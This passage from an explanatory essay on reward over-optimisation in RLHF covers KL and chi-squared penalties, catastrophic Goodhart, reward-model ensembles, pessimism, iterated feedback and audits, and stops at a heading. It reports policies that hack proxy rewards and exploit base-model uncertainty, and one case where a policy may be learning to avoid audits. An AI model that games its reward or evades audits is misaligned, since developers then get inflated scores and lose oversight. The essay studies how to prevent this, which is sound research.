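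The slow growth is therefore well supported, but the exact form is less so. For the smallest proxy, log M without the square root explained 99.0% of the variation, and with noisy labels it fitted slightly better than √(log M). For the larger proxies, trained on noiseless labels, the predicted form fitted better. Each fit used ten points and left the slope and intercept free, so it tested the shape of the curve but not the constant in the bound. The gold scores were not normally distributed, which suggests the pattern doesn't depend on normality. Aouad and colleagues leave tests with human preferences and policy training to future work.

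Converting the formula into nats requires a value for p. Best-of-8,192 reaches only about 8 nats, so with p = 1 the divergence limit would be the tighter one for any data set larger than about 1,500 comparisons, and more data would not raise the ceiling. But in the experiment the peak kept rising up to 300,000 comparisons, which implies that p is far below 1 or that real proxies extract much less than the ideal. A developer can conclude that the KL budget should grow slowly with the data, but not what the budget should be.

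### When a tiny divergence hides a huge change in reward

The bound of σ√(2K) assumes that rewards are normally distributed. If they aren't, a limit on KL divergence may barely constrain the proxy reward. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) write the proxy reward as true utility plus an error. They call a distribution heavy-tailed if the chance of a value above t shrinks more slowly than any exponential in t, which makes extreme values less rare than under a normal distribution. If the error makes the proxy reward heavy-tailed under the base policy, some policies achieve arbitrarily high proxy reward with arbitrarily small KL divergence from the base policy.

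For example, suppose the base policy's responses have a reward above t with probability 1/t³. A new policy gives such responses with probability 10/t and otherwise keeps the base policy's proportions. These responses contribute at least 10 to the new policy's mean reward, whatever t is. The last column shows the KL divergence for a light tail, where the base policy's probability is e⁻ᵗ instead of 1/t³.

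| Threshold t | Share of responses above t | KL with a tail of 1/t³ | KL with a tail of e⁻ᵗ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1.06 nats | 9.7 nats |
| 10,000 | 0.1% | 0.020 nats | 10.0 nats |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 nats | 10.0 nats |

With the heavy tail, the KL divergence from the base policy approaches zero as the policy relies on rarer and more extreme responses. In the bottom row, the policy draws 99.999% of its responses in the same proportions as the base policy, so average true utility hardly changes, provided that true utility is not also heavy-tailed. In this case, what Kwa and colleagues call catastrophic Goodhart is a failure to improve on the base policy rather than a large drop below it.

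With light tails, a small KL divergence allows only a small gain in reward. If the error is also independent of true utility, and true utility has no upper limit, the optimal policy's average true utility grows without bound as the KL penalty weakens, so a developer could optimise hard.

To find out which case applies, the researchers tested two open reward models, with about 1.4 and 7 billion parameters, on tens of thousands of texts. Some texts were random tokens and others were written by a chatbot. The scores looked light-tailed, except for the larger model's scores on random tokens, which were ambiguous. The researchers also searched for token sequences with unusually high scores. A policy that produced the best of these sequences 1% of the time would gain less than 0.03 points of reward, despite a KL divergence of 13 nats. The search covered a tiny fraction of the more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible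 sequences, so it can't rule out heavy tails at more extreme scores.

Independence is the less plausible assumption. Kwa and colleagues think real reward models violate it, and they show that it isn't enough for errors to average zero at every level of true utility. Suppose true utility is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The proxy is exact for responses more than one unit from the average, and for the rest it has unbiased normal errors with a standard deviation of 2. A very high score then almost always belongs to a mediocre response with a large error. As a developer demands higher scores, the average true utility of the responses that qualify levels off at about 1.

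This also helps to explain the falling curves. Gao and colleagues proved that if proxy reward equals gold reward plus independent normal noise, then expected gold reward always rises with proxy reward. If the noise varies as much as the gold reward, expected gold reward rises half as fast as proxy reward. Since they observed a fall, the proxy's errors must be more systematic than that. They mainly suspect responses unlike those in the training data, where a proxy may, for instance, keep rewarding length after extra length has stopped helping. Kwa and colleagues likewise suspect that whatever makes a proxy greatly overrate a response also tends to make the response worse. They allow that OpenAI's reward models might have had heavy-tailed errors instead, but conclude that in either case the KL penalty alone can't explain why RLHF has worked.

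The theorems do not predict that training would find the policies in the table, since other policies may satisfy the same objective better. Developers can also remove a heavy tail by capping the reward. This is harmless when extreme scores are mistakes, but capping a stock-trading agent's reward would make it ignore the rare huge gains and losses that matter most.

### Measuring distance differently

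KL divergence averages the logarithm of the ratio of each response's new probability to its old one. The chi-squared divergence averages the ratio itself and subtracts 1, so a few enormous ratios dominate it. The policy in the middle row of the table has a KL divergence of 0.020 nats but a chi-squared divergence of one million. In the bottom row, the KL divergence is even lower, but the chi-squared divergence is a hundred million.

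Using this measure, *Correlated Proxies* contains a proof that staying near the base policy protects true reward. Let r be the correlation between proxy and true reward under the base policy, and measure each gain in standard deviations of that reward under the base policy. Then

$$\text{true gain} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{r}\left(\text{proxy gain} - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right)$$

Gans's example, where the correlation r is 0.88, shows how informative the formula can be. At a KL weight of 0.03, the proxy gain is 0.97 and the chi-squared divergence is 0.99, so the formula guarantees a true gain of at least 0.57 standard deviations, compared with an actual gain of 0.75. In the limit of hard optimisation, the chi-squared divergence reaches 49 and the formula allows a loss of up to 2.4 standard deviations, compared with an actual loss of 2.2. The formula requires finite variances but no further assumptions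 about tails or independence. However, someone has to estimate r by comparing proxy scores with true judgements on the base policy's responses.

The choice between a KL and a chi-squared penalty made little difference when tested on a language model. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan trained policies against a small reward model and scored them with a larger one. The base policy scored 16.37, and unrestricted optimisation reduced this to 9.16. At their best settings, the KL penalty gave 16.81 and the chi-squared penalty 16.94, a difference smaller than the variation between KL runs. Chi-squared worked over a wider range of settings, which helps developers who can't see the true reward. Both penalties prevented the collapse, which is good evidence for limited optimisation in general.

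Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, created conditions in which KL divergence should fail. They raised the proxy's scores to powers as high as the tenth, which kept the order of the responses but made the extremes far larger. The gold reward rose and then collapsed with a KL penalty, but usually rose and levelled off with Rényi divergences, a family that includes a close relative of chi-squared. They also prove that best-of-n limits the expected proxy reward for a broad class of heavy tails, because n draws can make no response more than n times as likely. The researchers say that common open reward models usually look light-tailed on ordinary prompts, so the experiment shows that this failure is possible, not that it is frequent.

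The measure of divergence from the base policy matters more for agents that act over many steps. In one simulation in *Correlated Proxies*, a policy gives insulin to a diabetic patient, and the proxy puts too much weight on the cost of insulin. Giving slightly less insulin than the base policy at each step eventually takes the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range. A KL penalty on individual actions left the policy no better than the base policy, with a true reward of −73,400 against −72,600. A chi-squared penalty on how often the policy reached each combination of state and action raised the true reward to −47,600, close to the −43,400 from training on the true reward. Penalising changes in actions is equivalent to penalising changes in these frequencies for a chatbot that gives a single response, but not for an agent that uses tools through a long task.

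### Deciding when to stop

To stop early, developers must notice when quality peaks, and the proxy reward doesn't show this. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends judging the final system with fresh human judgements, adversarial prompts and safety tests. Applied to a few saved versions of the policy, the same checks would show roughly where quality stops rising. Because Gao and colleagues' curves are flat near the top, relying on a rough estimate would lose little average reward. Rare but serious failures are harder to catch this way, since a sample of a few hundred responses may not include one. Disagreement among several reward models is another possible warning sign.

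Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, developed a stopping rule that needs no judgements during training. They treat each reward function as a direction in the space of possible behaviour. The rule requires developers to know θ, the largest possible angle between the proxy and the true reward, which nobody knows for a language model. Any change of policy that makes an angle of less than 90° − θ with the proxy's direction must also raise the true reward, so training stops when no such change remains. The rule provably prevents a fall in true reward, but stopping early lost an average of 10% to 44% of the reward in their tests. The tests used small artificial environments with random rewards, where true reward fell during optimisation in only 19.3% of 30,400 cases.

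Developers also have to choose which policy the model should stay near. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) compares a fixed KL penalty with a procedure that periodically makes the current policy the new reference. The formula for the optimal policy implies that i rounds with weight β produce the same policy as one round with weight β/i, provided each round reaches its optimum. In the experiments, however, resetting the reference gave better results than lowering the weight on the same schedule, so the intermediate steps of training seem to matter as well as the final distance from the starting policy. Resetting does not work in every setting. In mathematics training, *ARMOR* (2026) found that KL penalties towards the best version of the policy so far did not give both stability and further improvement. A penalty towards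 the original base model made performance deteriorate quickly.

Finally, the base policy may be less trustworthy than the people it imitates. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, consider a base policy that predicts what trusted people would do and is properly uncertain about it. In a situation unlike any in its training data, such a predictor must give some probability to actions that those people would never take, because it can't rule them out. An agent can then raise that probability with only a modest increase in KL divergence. They prove that in new situations an advanced agent can get nearly the maximum reward this way, and that the problem shrinks extremely slowly as training data accumulate. When they trained a language model under a KL penalty towards Mixtral, an open model from 2023, it exploited the same weakness, with results they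 describe as bad but not catastrophic. They propose a base policy that asks for help when it is uncertain, but the version with proven guarantees requires too much computation to run.

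## The case for optimising against several reward functions

Limits on optimisation restrict every change to a policy, including changes that would clearly improve its responses. In the accuracy and reassurance example, every weighted average of the two properties ranks (5, 5) above all the recorded responses, so a policy can safely move there. The averages disagree about (0, 10), and fitting a single function hides the disagreement. Developers who keep the alternative reward functions can train the policy to do acceptably under all of them and optimise hard where the functions agree.

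Suppose developers measure each policy's gain over the base policy under every reward function they kept, and choose the policy whose smallest gain is largest. The base policy's own gain is zero under all of them, so the chosen policy's smallest gain is at least zero. If the true reward function is among those kept, the chosen policy's true gain is at least as large as its smallest gain, so it can't truly be worse than the base policy. This holds at any KL divergence, but only if the true function is in the set.

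Pessimism means scoring a response near the low end of the range the data allow. With neural networks, developers usually approximate the set of reward functions consistent with the data by using an ensemble of several reward models, whose scores they combine into one.

### Rules for combining scores

The simplest rules take the mean, the median or the minimum of the models' scores. Another subtracts a multiple of their spread from the mean. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, measured the spread by the variance, with a weight λ that the developer chooses:

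$$R = \text{mean} - \lambda \cdot \text{variance}$$

Here is what the rules give when the two reward functions are r = a and r = s.

| Response (a, s) | Mean | Minimum | Mean − 0.5 × variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 3) | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| (5, 5) | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| (4, 6) | 5 | 4 | 4.5 |
| (2, 8) | 5 | 2 | 0.5 |
| (0, 10) | 5 | 0 | −7.5 |

The mean is 5 everywhere on the limit a + s = 10, so maximising it can still select (0, 10). Averaging several functions gives another weighted average of the two properties, which does not penalise unfamiliar responses. On the same limit, the minimum and the mean minus any positive multiple of the variance are both highest at (5, 5).

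With two functions, the median is the same as the mean. With three or more, a single extreme score doesn't distort the median. If three models give 2, 2 and 50, the mean is 18 and the median is 2. But the median still depends on what most of the functions reward. Suppose a third function puts 90% of its weight on reassurance. Its score always lies between a and s, so it is always the median, and the response with the highest median is again (0, 10).

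The variance penalty can steer training away from a response that every reward function rates higher, which taking the minimum never does. If answers could be longer and one of them scored (6, 16), both functions would rate it above (5, 5). But its variance is 25, so with λ = 0.5 its combined score is −1.5, compared with 5 for (5, 5). The right λ also depends on the scale of the scores, because doubling them all doubles the mean but quadruples the variance.

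Developers can take the minimum across reward functions for each response or for the policy's average scores. Suppose half of a policy's responses score 0 under one function and 10 under another, and the other half score the reverse. The policy averages 5 under both functions, so the minimum of its averages is 5, the same as for a policy whose responses always score 5 under both. If developers take the minimum for each response, the first policy scores 0 and the second still scores 5.

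### Inverse Reward Design and the need for a common zero

This idea predates RLHF for language models. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) studied hand-written reward functions and proposed that a robot should treat the written reward as evidence about what the engineer wants, not as its definition. The engineer chose that reward because it produced good behaviour in the environments they had in mind, so any other reward function that would have produced similar behaviour there is about as likely to be the true one.

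In the paper's main example, a robot crosses a grid of dirt and grass to reach a target. The training map contains no lava, but 5% of the test map is lava. Any reward for crossing lava would have led to the same behaviour in training, so training gives no basis for ruling any out. The robot samples from the possible reward functions and plans the route with the best worst-case result across the samples, which avoids the lava. A robot that takes the written reward literally may drive through the lava.

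A variant of the experiment is close to the accuracy and reassurance example. The robot had two sensors, and both identified the terrain correctly in training. In the test, lava produced the same reading as the target on one sensor and the same reading as grass on the other. Worst-case planning led the robot to the real target, where the two sensors' readings matched. The method worked less well when the engineer's reward depended on a classifier that sorted the terrain into the known types. The robot then had to infer the possible rewards from routes planned using the classifier's labels, which are not a simple weighted sum of its sensor readings.

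Taking a minimum also requires the reward functions to share a zero point, which doesn't matter when maximising a single reward. The comparisons don't determine that zero point, since r = s + 20 fits them exactly as well as r = s. But the minimum of a and s + 20 is always a, because a can't exceed 10, so maximising it gives (10, 0) and the second function has no influence.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried several ways to choose a common zero point for the reward functions. If every function gives the robot's starting position a reward of zero, the robot stays where it is when it is very unsure. Assigning zero reward to the average behaviour from training worked best in their tests, though they expected the best choice to depend on the situation. In the accuracy and reassurance example, subtracting each function's score for any one recorded response restores the answer (5, 5), because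 a = s in every recorded response.

The functions must also share a unit, because doubling the second function's scores moves the point with the highest minimum from (5, 5) to about (6.7, 3.3) in the original units.

### What pessimism can guarantee

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023) give the idea a firmer basis in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*. They assume that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, and prove that a policy trained on the best-fitting reward can fail however many comparisons people make, while a pessimistic policy succeeds on the same data.

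Their proof uses four responses and two properties. The first property lowers the true reward by 1, and the second raises it by 0.1.

| Response | First property | Second property | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | yes | −0.9 |
| B | yes | no | −1 |
| C | no | no | 0 |
| D | no | yes | 0.1 |

People compare A with B many times but compare B with C only once. Under the Bradley–Terry model, they have a 27% chance of choosing B in that one comparison, although C is better. If they do, the best fit treats the first property as valuable, and the policy gives A or B, which are both at least one point worse than D. More comparisons of A with B don't help, because both have the first property.

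The pessimistic method considers every set of weights that fits the data reasonably well and gives each response the lowest score that any of them produces. A single comparison gives little information about the first property, so A and B get low scores. Many comparisons cover the second property, so D's score approaches its true value of 0.1 and the policy chooses D.

The general proof is similar. Let J(π) be a policy's true average reward and Ĵ(π) its pessimistic estimate, which with high probability is no higher than J(π). If π̂ is the policy with the highest estimate and π* is any other policy, then

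$$J(\hat\pi) \;\ge\; \hat J(\hat\pi) \;\ge\; \hat J(\pi^*)$$

so π̂ falls short of π* by at most J(π*) − Ĵ(π*). This shortfall depends only on how well the data determine the reward of π*. It does not matter how badly they determine the reward of everything else. With a policy trained on the best fit, by contrast, an error about any response can do harm if it pushes that response to the top.

The guarantee that pessimism provides is therefore limited by coverage, the degree to which the data include responses like a given policy's. In the accuracy and reassurance example, the data cover (5, 5), because moving from (1, 1) to (5, 5) raises both properties together, as in the recorded comparisons, but they don't cover (10, 0). The pessimistic policy is guaranteed to do about as well as (5, 5), but it isn't guaranteed to match (10, 0), even if people want only accuracy.

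Zhu and colleagues worked with fixed features. When the reward is a nonlinear function of its parameters, part of their error bound does not shrink with more data, and their algorithm may not run on a neural network without changes. They suggest approximations, including the KL penalty for moving away from the base policy, which Ouyang and colleagues used for InstructGPT. On this reading, the KL penalty is a crude form of pessimism that treats distance from the base policy as a measure of uncertainty.

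Liu and colleagues, in *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF*, found a form of pessimism that is easier to use. Their policy plays against an adversary that chooses the reward function:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \min_{r}\; \Big\{ \eta\,\big[\,\text{gain}_r(\pi) - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)\,\big] + \text{loss}(r) \Big\}$$

Here gain_r(π) is the policy's average reward under r minus that of a baseline policy, so every reward function has the same zero point. The loss measures how badly r fits the comparisons. The adversary chooses a function that gives the policy a low gain, but it is penalised for any misfit, so developers don't need a strict cutoff for which functions count as consistent with the comparisons. The weight η sets how much misfit the adversary tolerates.

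Under the theorem, the policy's shortfall against any covered policy shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the number of comparisons. This holds for very general classes of reward function, but the constant in the bound is very large. It includes the factor (1 + eᴿ)², where R is the range of possible rewards. For R = 5 this factor is about 22,000, and even with a million comparisons the bound is larger than the whole range of rewards. The theorem supports the design of the method but is no use for predicting its results on a real data set.

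The practical version has no separate adversary. Under some conditions on the class of reward functions, the order of the maximum and the minimum can be swapped. The adversary then chooses a reward function under which even the best policy gains little over the baseline, and that policy already gives the baseline's responses high probability. The problem therefore reduces to direct preference optimisation plus a term that rewards the policy for imitating the baseline. Liu and colleagues use the preferred responses in the data as the baseline.

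In an example with three responses, adding the imitation term makes the policy give the best response every time, which direct preference optimisation alone did not ensure. Language models with about 7 billion parameters also did better on two standard chat benchmarks with this term than without it. The proof that the orders can be swapped works for some reward models, such as linear ones, but neural networks of a fixed size may not meet its conditions.

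### Ensembles against a gold reward

The best early evidence for ensembles comes from Coste and colleagues, who repeated Gao and colleagues' experiment with open models. The gold reward model had 7 billion parameters, the policy had 1.4 billion, and most of the proxies had 44 million. Each ensemble contained five proxies trained on the same comparisons, which covered 46,000 prompts. The proxies differed only in the random seed, which set the starting values of the output layer and the order of the data. In half of the experiments, the researchers reversed 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement among human raters.

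"Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization" (Coste et al., 2023) tested three ways of combining the rewards from several models: taking the mean, taking the minimum, and subtracting a variance penalty from the mean. It used best-of-n sampling with n up to 12,500, a KL divergence of about 8.4 nats from the initial policy. With clean labels, all three rules ended with a gold reward about 30% higher than single reward models reached on average. With noisy labels, the gain was as much as 75%. The minimum and the variance penalty showed no over-optimisation in either case, but with noisy labels the gold reward under the mean eventually fell.

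Since the mean did about as well as the others on clean labels, much of the gain there probably came from averaging out random errors rather than from pessimism. The percentages compare results at the end of the run, so a developer who stopped optimising a single model at its peak would have gained less from an ensemble.

In reinforcement learning with no KL penalty, using the ensemble's minimum reward or penalising its variance reduced over-optimisation but did not eliminate it. Adding a KL penalty with a weight of 0.01 prevented it without noticeably lowering the final gold reward. A single reward model needed a weight of 0.2, which lowered the final gold reward considerably. An ensemble therefore lets the policy move further from the base policy before the gold reward falls, as its supporters claim.

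Coste and colleagues also tracked how much the five models' scores differed during training. With noisy labels, the variance of the scores grew about 2.5-fold when the policy maximised their mean, but by only about 20% with the variance penalty. This suggests that optimisation without the penalty pushes a policy towards responses that the models score differently, as the theory predicts.

Five reward models take more computing power to train and run than one. Coste and colleagues point out that fine-tuning several copies of a small model takes less computing power than pretraining a larger one, and they saw little benefit from adding a fifth model. In *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024), three output layers share a single network, which removes most of the extra computation. This also reduced over-optimisation, with a proxy of 1.3 billion parameters and a gold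 model of 6.7 billion. But models that share a network have fewer ways to differ, and the method relies on their disagreement.

### Mixing caution with a best guess

Yan, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs*, argue that a pure minimum is too cautious and tends to give mediocre results everywhere. They maximise a mixture:

$$J = w\,J_{\text{nominal}} + (1-w)\,J_{\text{worst}}$$

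The nominal term uses a single best guess at the reward, and the other term uses the worst case over the ensemble. The ensemble consists of five output layers on a shared network with 8 billion parameters. Each layer gives a mean and a standard deviation, and the one with the smallest standard deviation supplies the best guess. The layers are fitted to the scores by squared error, partly so that all five use the same range.

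After 800 training steps, average accuracy on their benchmarks was 2.4% higher with w = 0.4 than with the nominal reward alone, and 2.0% higher with w = 0.6. Training on the minimum score beat training on the maximum on 12 of 16 benchmarks, and the mean came in between. The researchers say this is because a prompt usually has many good answers, so a policy that wrongly avoids one can find another, while a policy that wrongly pursues a bad answer may hack the reward. The benchmarks mostly test knowledge, reasoning and arithmetic, so they are only indirect evidence about what people prefer.

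The compromise can also lose the minimum's protection against extremes. Suppose the best guess in the accuracy and reassurance example is r = s. With w = 0.4, the mixture is highest at (5, 5). With w = 0.6, it is 5 at (5, 5) but 6 at (0, 10), so optimising it pushes the policy to (0, 10).

Another experiment suggests that taking the ensemble's minimum score works partly by weakening the training signal. When random numbers replaced the scores for 200 steps, performance fell most with a single random score, less with the minimum of several, and least with a constant score. The minimum of five random scores varies only about two-thirds as much as a single score, so it moves the policy less. An ensemble may therefore help partly because it is another way of limiting optimisation.

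### Uncertainty penalties since 2024

In a 2024 talk, Gopalan reported that ten independently trained reward models gave different scores to a harmless answer about Superman, and argued that penalising variance amounts to maximising a lower bound on the reward. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) describes a test of this penalty with ten reward models of 2 billion parameters each and a separate model as the true reward. The true rewards of responses varied much less for policies trained with the penalty than for those trained with ordinary PPO. This makes the policies more reliable but doesn't necessarily mean their responses are better on average, since a policy that hardly changes in training may also give consistent responses.

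Other recent methods estimate uncertainty with a single model. In *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model* (2025), the reward model gives each response a distribution of scores. During training, the method estimates the uncertainty of each new response's score by comparing its distribution with those of recent responses, and lowers the reward when the uncertainty is high. This is meant to keep the policy among responses that the reward model can score with low uncertainty.

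For best-of-n, *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) proposes a penalty that is small for typical responses from the base policy and large for unusual ones. If the penalty is always at least as large as the reward model's overestimate, the penalised score never exceeds the true reward. The penalty was trained only on primary-school mathematics problems, then tested on harder mathematics and general reasoning, because a penalty that works only on familiar tasks would be of little use against unfamiliar responses.

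*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) gives uncertain responses less weight in each update of the policy. This avoids the extra computation of an ensemble, but it is weaker than pessimism. It only slows the policy's movement towards a response that the reward model overrates, whereas a pessimistic score can push the policy away from that response.

### Which reward functions to include

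All these methods depend on which reward functions the developer keeps. A function that gives −1,000,000 to every response nobody has compared also fits the data. If the set includes it, the minimum reward for any new response is at most −1,000,000, so the policy can't improve on the recorded responses. The developer has to exclude absurd functions without excluding the true one, and nobody has a precise rule for doing this with language models.

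In an ensemble, the training process determines which reward functions are included. Suppose two reward models score responses on accuracy and reassurance, and put 60% and 70% of their weight on reassurance. Both give a response rated 5 for accuracy and 5 for reassurance a score of 5, but they give one rated 0 for accuracy and 10 for reassurance scores of 6 and 7. Taking the minimum score therefore favours the inaccurate response, because neither model gives accuracy more weight than reassurance. Members may also share an error completely, as Eisenstein and colleagues found in 2023, and then no rule for combining their scores can remove it. Yan and colleagues suggest adding reward models trained on different data, as well as scores from other companies' language models. This makes the set more varied, but the lowest score then decides the result, even when it comes from a member that judges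 responses poorly.

Even with the right set of reward functions, caution can lead to a worse result. If people care only about accuracy, (5, 5) gives them half as much as (10, 0). Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge the same limitation in their robot, which would avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold just as it avoids lava. They expected that the robot would eventually have to use its uncertainty to decide what to ask the designer.

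## The case for collecting new preferences during training

In RLHF, developers can ask people about unfamiliar responses instead of guessing which reward functions to keep. When the policy begins to give a new kind of response, people compare examples of it, and their choices rule out the reward functions that misjudged it. On this view, the naive pipeline goes wrong by freezing the reward model, and hard optimisation does no lasting damage if developers keep collecting people's judgements as the policy's responses change.

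The best-known early evidence comes from a 2017 test by Christiano and colleagues. Normally, their agent trained on the predicted reward while people compared clips of its behaviour and the reward predictor learned from all the comparisons so far. When the researchers instead collected all the comparisons at the start of training, an agent playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to endless rallies.

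In this test, a program made the comparisons using the game's true score, so human error can't explain the failure. The agent failed because all 5,500 comparisons came too early. An untrained Pong player loses almost every point, so the predictor probably learned from the early clips that losing a point is bad, but learned little about winning one. Once the agent could return the ball, its play no longer resembled those clips.

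The test is weaker evidence about language models than about game-playing agents. The agents started from random play, so they had no sensible base policy and no KL penalty to keep them near one. A supporter of limited optimisation can reply that such a penalty might have prevented the failure.

### How fresh comparisons correct the reward model

In the accuracy and reassurance example, suppose people want only accuracy but training has produced the reward function r = s. Fresh comparisons correct it as follows:

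1. The policy moves from (3, 3) towards more reassuring responses, such as (2, 8).
2. People compare (2, 8) with (3, 3) and choose (3, 3).
3. Under r = s, the probability of that choice was 0.7%. Under r = a, it was 73%. This single comparison makes r = a about 109 times more likely relative to r = s.
4. The refitted reward model scores (2, 8) below (3, 3), and the policy moves away from it.

The strength of this method is that developers don't need to cover the whole space of possible responses. Optimisation leads the policy to the ones that the reward model overrates, which are the ones worth asking people to judge. As *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) explains, this is why coverage limits what developers can learn from a fixed data set but matters less when they can collect more data.

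Collecting new preferences corrects overrated responses better than underrated ones. If the reward model wrongly gives low scores to answers that admit uncertainty, the policy stops giving such answers, so nobody compares them and their scores stay low. To correct this, developers have to explore by asking people to compare responses whose scores are uncertain. Christiano and colleagues generated ten times as many pairs of clips as they needed and showed people the pairs on which three reward predictors disagreed most. This crude form of exploration made results worse on some tasks. Pessimism, which means avoiding responses whose scores are uncertain, makes more sense than exploration when no further judgements are coming or when trying a bad response does real harm.

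### Several rounds of feedback

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested whether repeated rounds of feedback prevent over-optimisation or only delay it. A 7-billion-parameter gold reward model stood in for human raters. In each of four rounds, the current policy gave two answers to each of 1,000 prompts, the gold model chose between them, and the researchers trained a new 70-million-parameter proxy reward model. They then trained a 410-million-parameter policy against the proxy, with a very weak KL penalty.

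In the first round, the gold reward fell below zero once the KL divergence passed about 200 nats. When each round's policy started from the base policy, the gold reward in the fourth round stayed positive even at large divergences. The gap between proxy and gold rewards also shrank from round to round.

Some of this improvement came from having more data, since the best method pooled the comparisons from all the rounds. But proxies that used only the latest 1,000 comparisons also avoided the collapse, so it matters which policy's responses people compare. Old comparisons are still worth keeping, because without them a new reward model may no longer penalise a bad behaviour that an earlier round had corrected, and the policy can relearn it.

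Most methods gained little after the third round, and some over-optimisation remained after the fourth. As the proxy improves, each round has fewer errors left to correct. The proxy may also be too small to match a gold model 100 times its size. With a larger proxy of 160 million parameters, methods that combined the reward models from different rounds performed almost as well as pooling all the data.

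Wolf and colleagues also compared starting points for the policy in each round. Restarting from the base policy was the most robust. When they continued from the latest policy, the policy over-optimised again in the second round, and its mean gold reward did not rise above zero in the third or fourth. A better reward model couldn't fix this because over-optimisation had made the policy's responses less varied. Reinforcement learning can only reinforce responses that the policy still gives, and this policy rarely gave the better ones. Restarting restores the variety without losing what the reward model has learned from the earlier mistakes.

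Restarting from the base policy throws away the previous round's training and limits how much the policy can eventually improve. Starting from a point between the base policy and the latest one gave steady improvement but did not fix the runs that had over-optimised most.

In *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (2026), Asghari, Chute and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested much more frequent updates on a 9-billion-parameter language model. They simulated human choices with a reward model built on the larger Gemini 1.5 Pro. Their method updates the reward model and the policy after every 64 comparisons, and uses the reward model's uncertainty to choose which responses to compare. With fewer than 20,000 comparisons, its policy matched one trained against a frozen reward model fitted to 200,000. The researchers used the best saved version of the frozen-model policy, so early stopping can't account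 for the difference. They also project that their method would need a million comparisons to match a frozen reward model fitted to a billion, but this extrapolates far beyond the data.

Frequent updates alone do not keep training stable. According to Asghari and colleagues, earlier methods that updated continually on new comparisons improved for a while and then collapsed. Adding a small positive amount to the training signal for every response prevented this. Since that addition changes only how the policy learns from the scores, errors in the reward model were probably not the main cause of the collapse.

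### Checking a sample of responses

A cheaper option is to leave the reward model alone and check some of the policy's responses during training. Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, call these checks audits. They trained a policy with 1.7 billion parameters against a small proxy and used the average score of two larger reward models as the gold reward. An unaudited response receives its proxy reward r. An audited response receives its gold reward g, minus a fine if the proxy overrated it by more than a tolerance τ:

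$$\text{reward} = g - F\,\max(0,\; r - g - \tau)$$

For example, suppose a response has a proxy reward of 2, a gold reward of 0.5 and a tolerance of 0.5. With F = 5 the policy receives −4.5 for it, and with F = 50 it receives −49.5.

In the main comparison, the researchers lowered the fine F as they checked a larger share of responses, so that F times that share was always 1. If only the expected fine mattered, rare checks with large fines would work as well as frequent checks with small ones. Two language models then judged how often the trained policy's answers beat the base policy's.

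| Audits | Share of responses checked | Gold checks per run | F | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0 | none | 66.6% |
| Random | 2% | 6,100 | 50 | 67.2% |
| Random, without fines | 5% | 15,400 | 0 | 68.0% |
| Random | 5% | 15,400 | 20 | 70.8% |
| Random | 20% | 61,400 | 5 | 71.4% |
| Targeted | 8.2% | 25,200 | 20 | 73.1% |

Frequent mild audits worked better than rare severe ones. At a 2% audit rate, a few very large fines dominated the policy's updates. That rate halved the share of the proxy gain that wasn't matched by a gain in the gold reward, but the answers hardly improved. Checking 5% of responses gave most of the benefit, and checking 20% added less than one percentage point. The fines also mattered, since checking 5% of responses raised the win rate by 4.2 percentage points with fines but only 1.4 points without them.

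The targeted audits checked responses that the proxy scored much higher than a second reward model from another model family did. They gave the best result, but random audits raised the win rate by about as much per thousand checks. The two reward models also disagreed more often as training went on, so the share of responses checked under targeting rose from a planned 5% to 8.2%. Slightly more responses fell just below the audit threshold than a smooth curve predicts. This may mean that the policy was learning to avoid audits, although the difference from random audits could be due to chance.

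In the same experiment, training on the lower of two proxies' scores gave a win rate of 61.4%, worse than training on a single proxy without audits. This is evidence against relying on a small ensemble instead of gathering new information. However, even the 5% audits required about 15,000 gold judgements per run, which would cost much more to collect from people than from a reward model.

### Updating the reward model without asking anyone

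*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a method meant to keep the reward model up to date without new human judgements. The reward model takes as input both the text of a response and the policy's hidden states, the internal numbers that the policy computes while processing the response. At each training step, the method takes several responses to a prompt, treats the highest-scoring one as preferred to the lowest-scoring one, and trains a small part of the reward model on that pair.

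For a policy with 8 billion parameters, this raised the win rate on a standard chat benchmark from 30.2% to 38.2%. The reward model's accuracy on held-out comparisons rose from 72.3% to 78.6%. Replacing the hidden states with random noise lowered the win rate to 26.4%, so the hidden states evidently carry useful information.

This is good evidence for adapting the reward model to the policy, but adapting it this way can't resolve questions that the original comparisons left open. If the reward model has learned r = s, it gives (0, 10) the highest score and labels it the preferred response, and training on that label makes the model favour reassurance even more. Only a person's choice or other outside information can show that the score was wrong. The accuracy test also used ordinary comparisons, which may not include the responses a heavily optimised policy gives.

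### Assistance games

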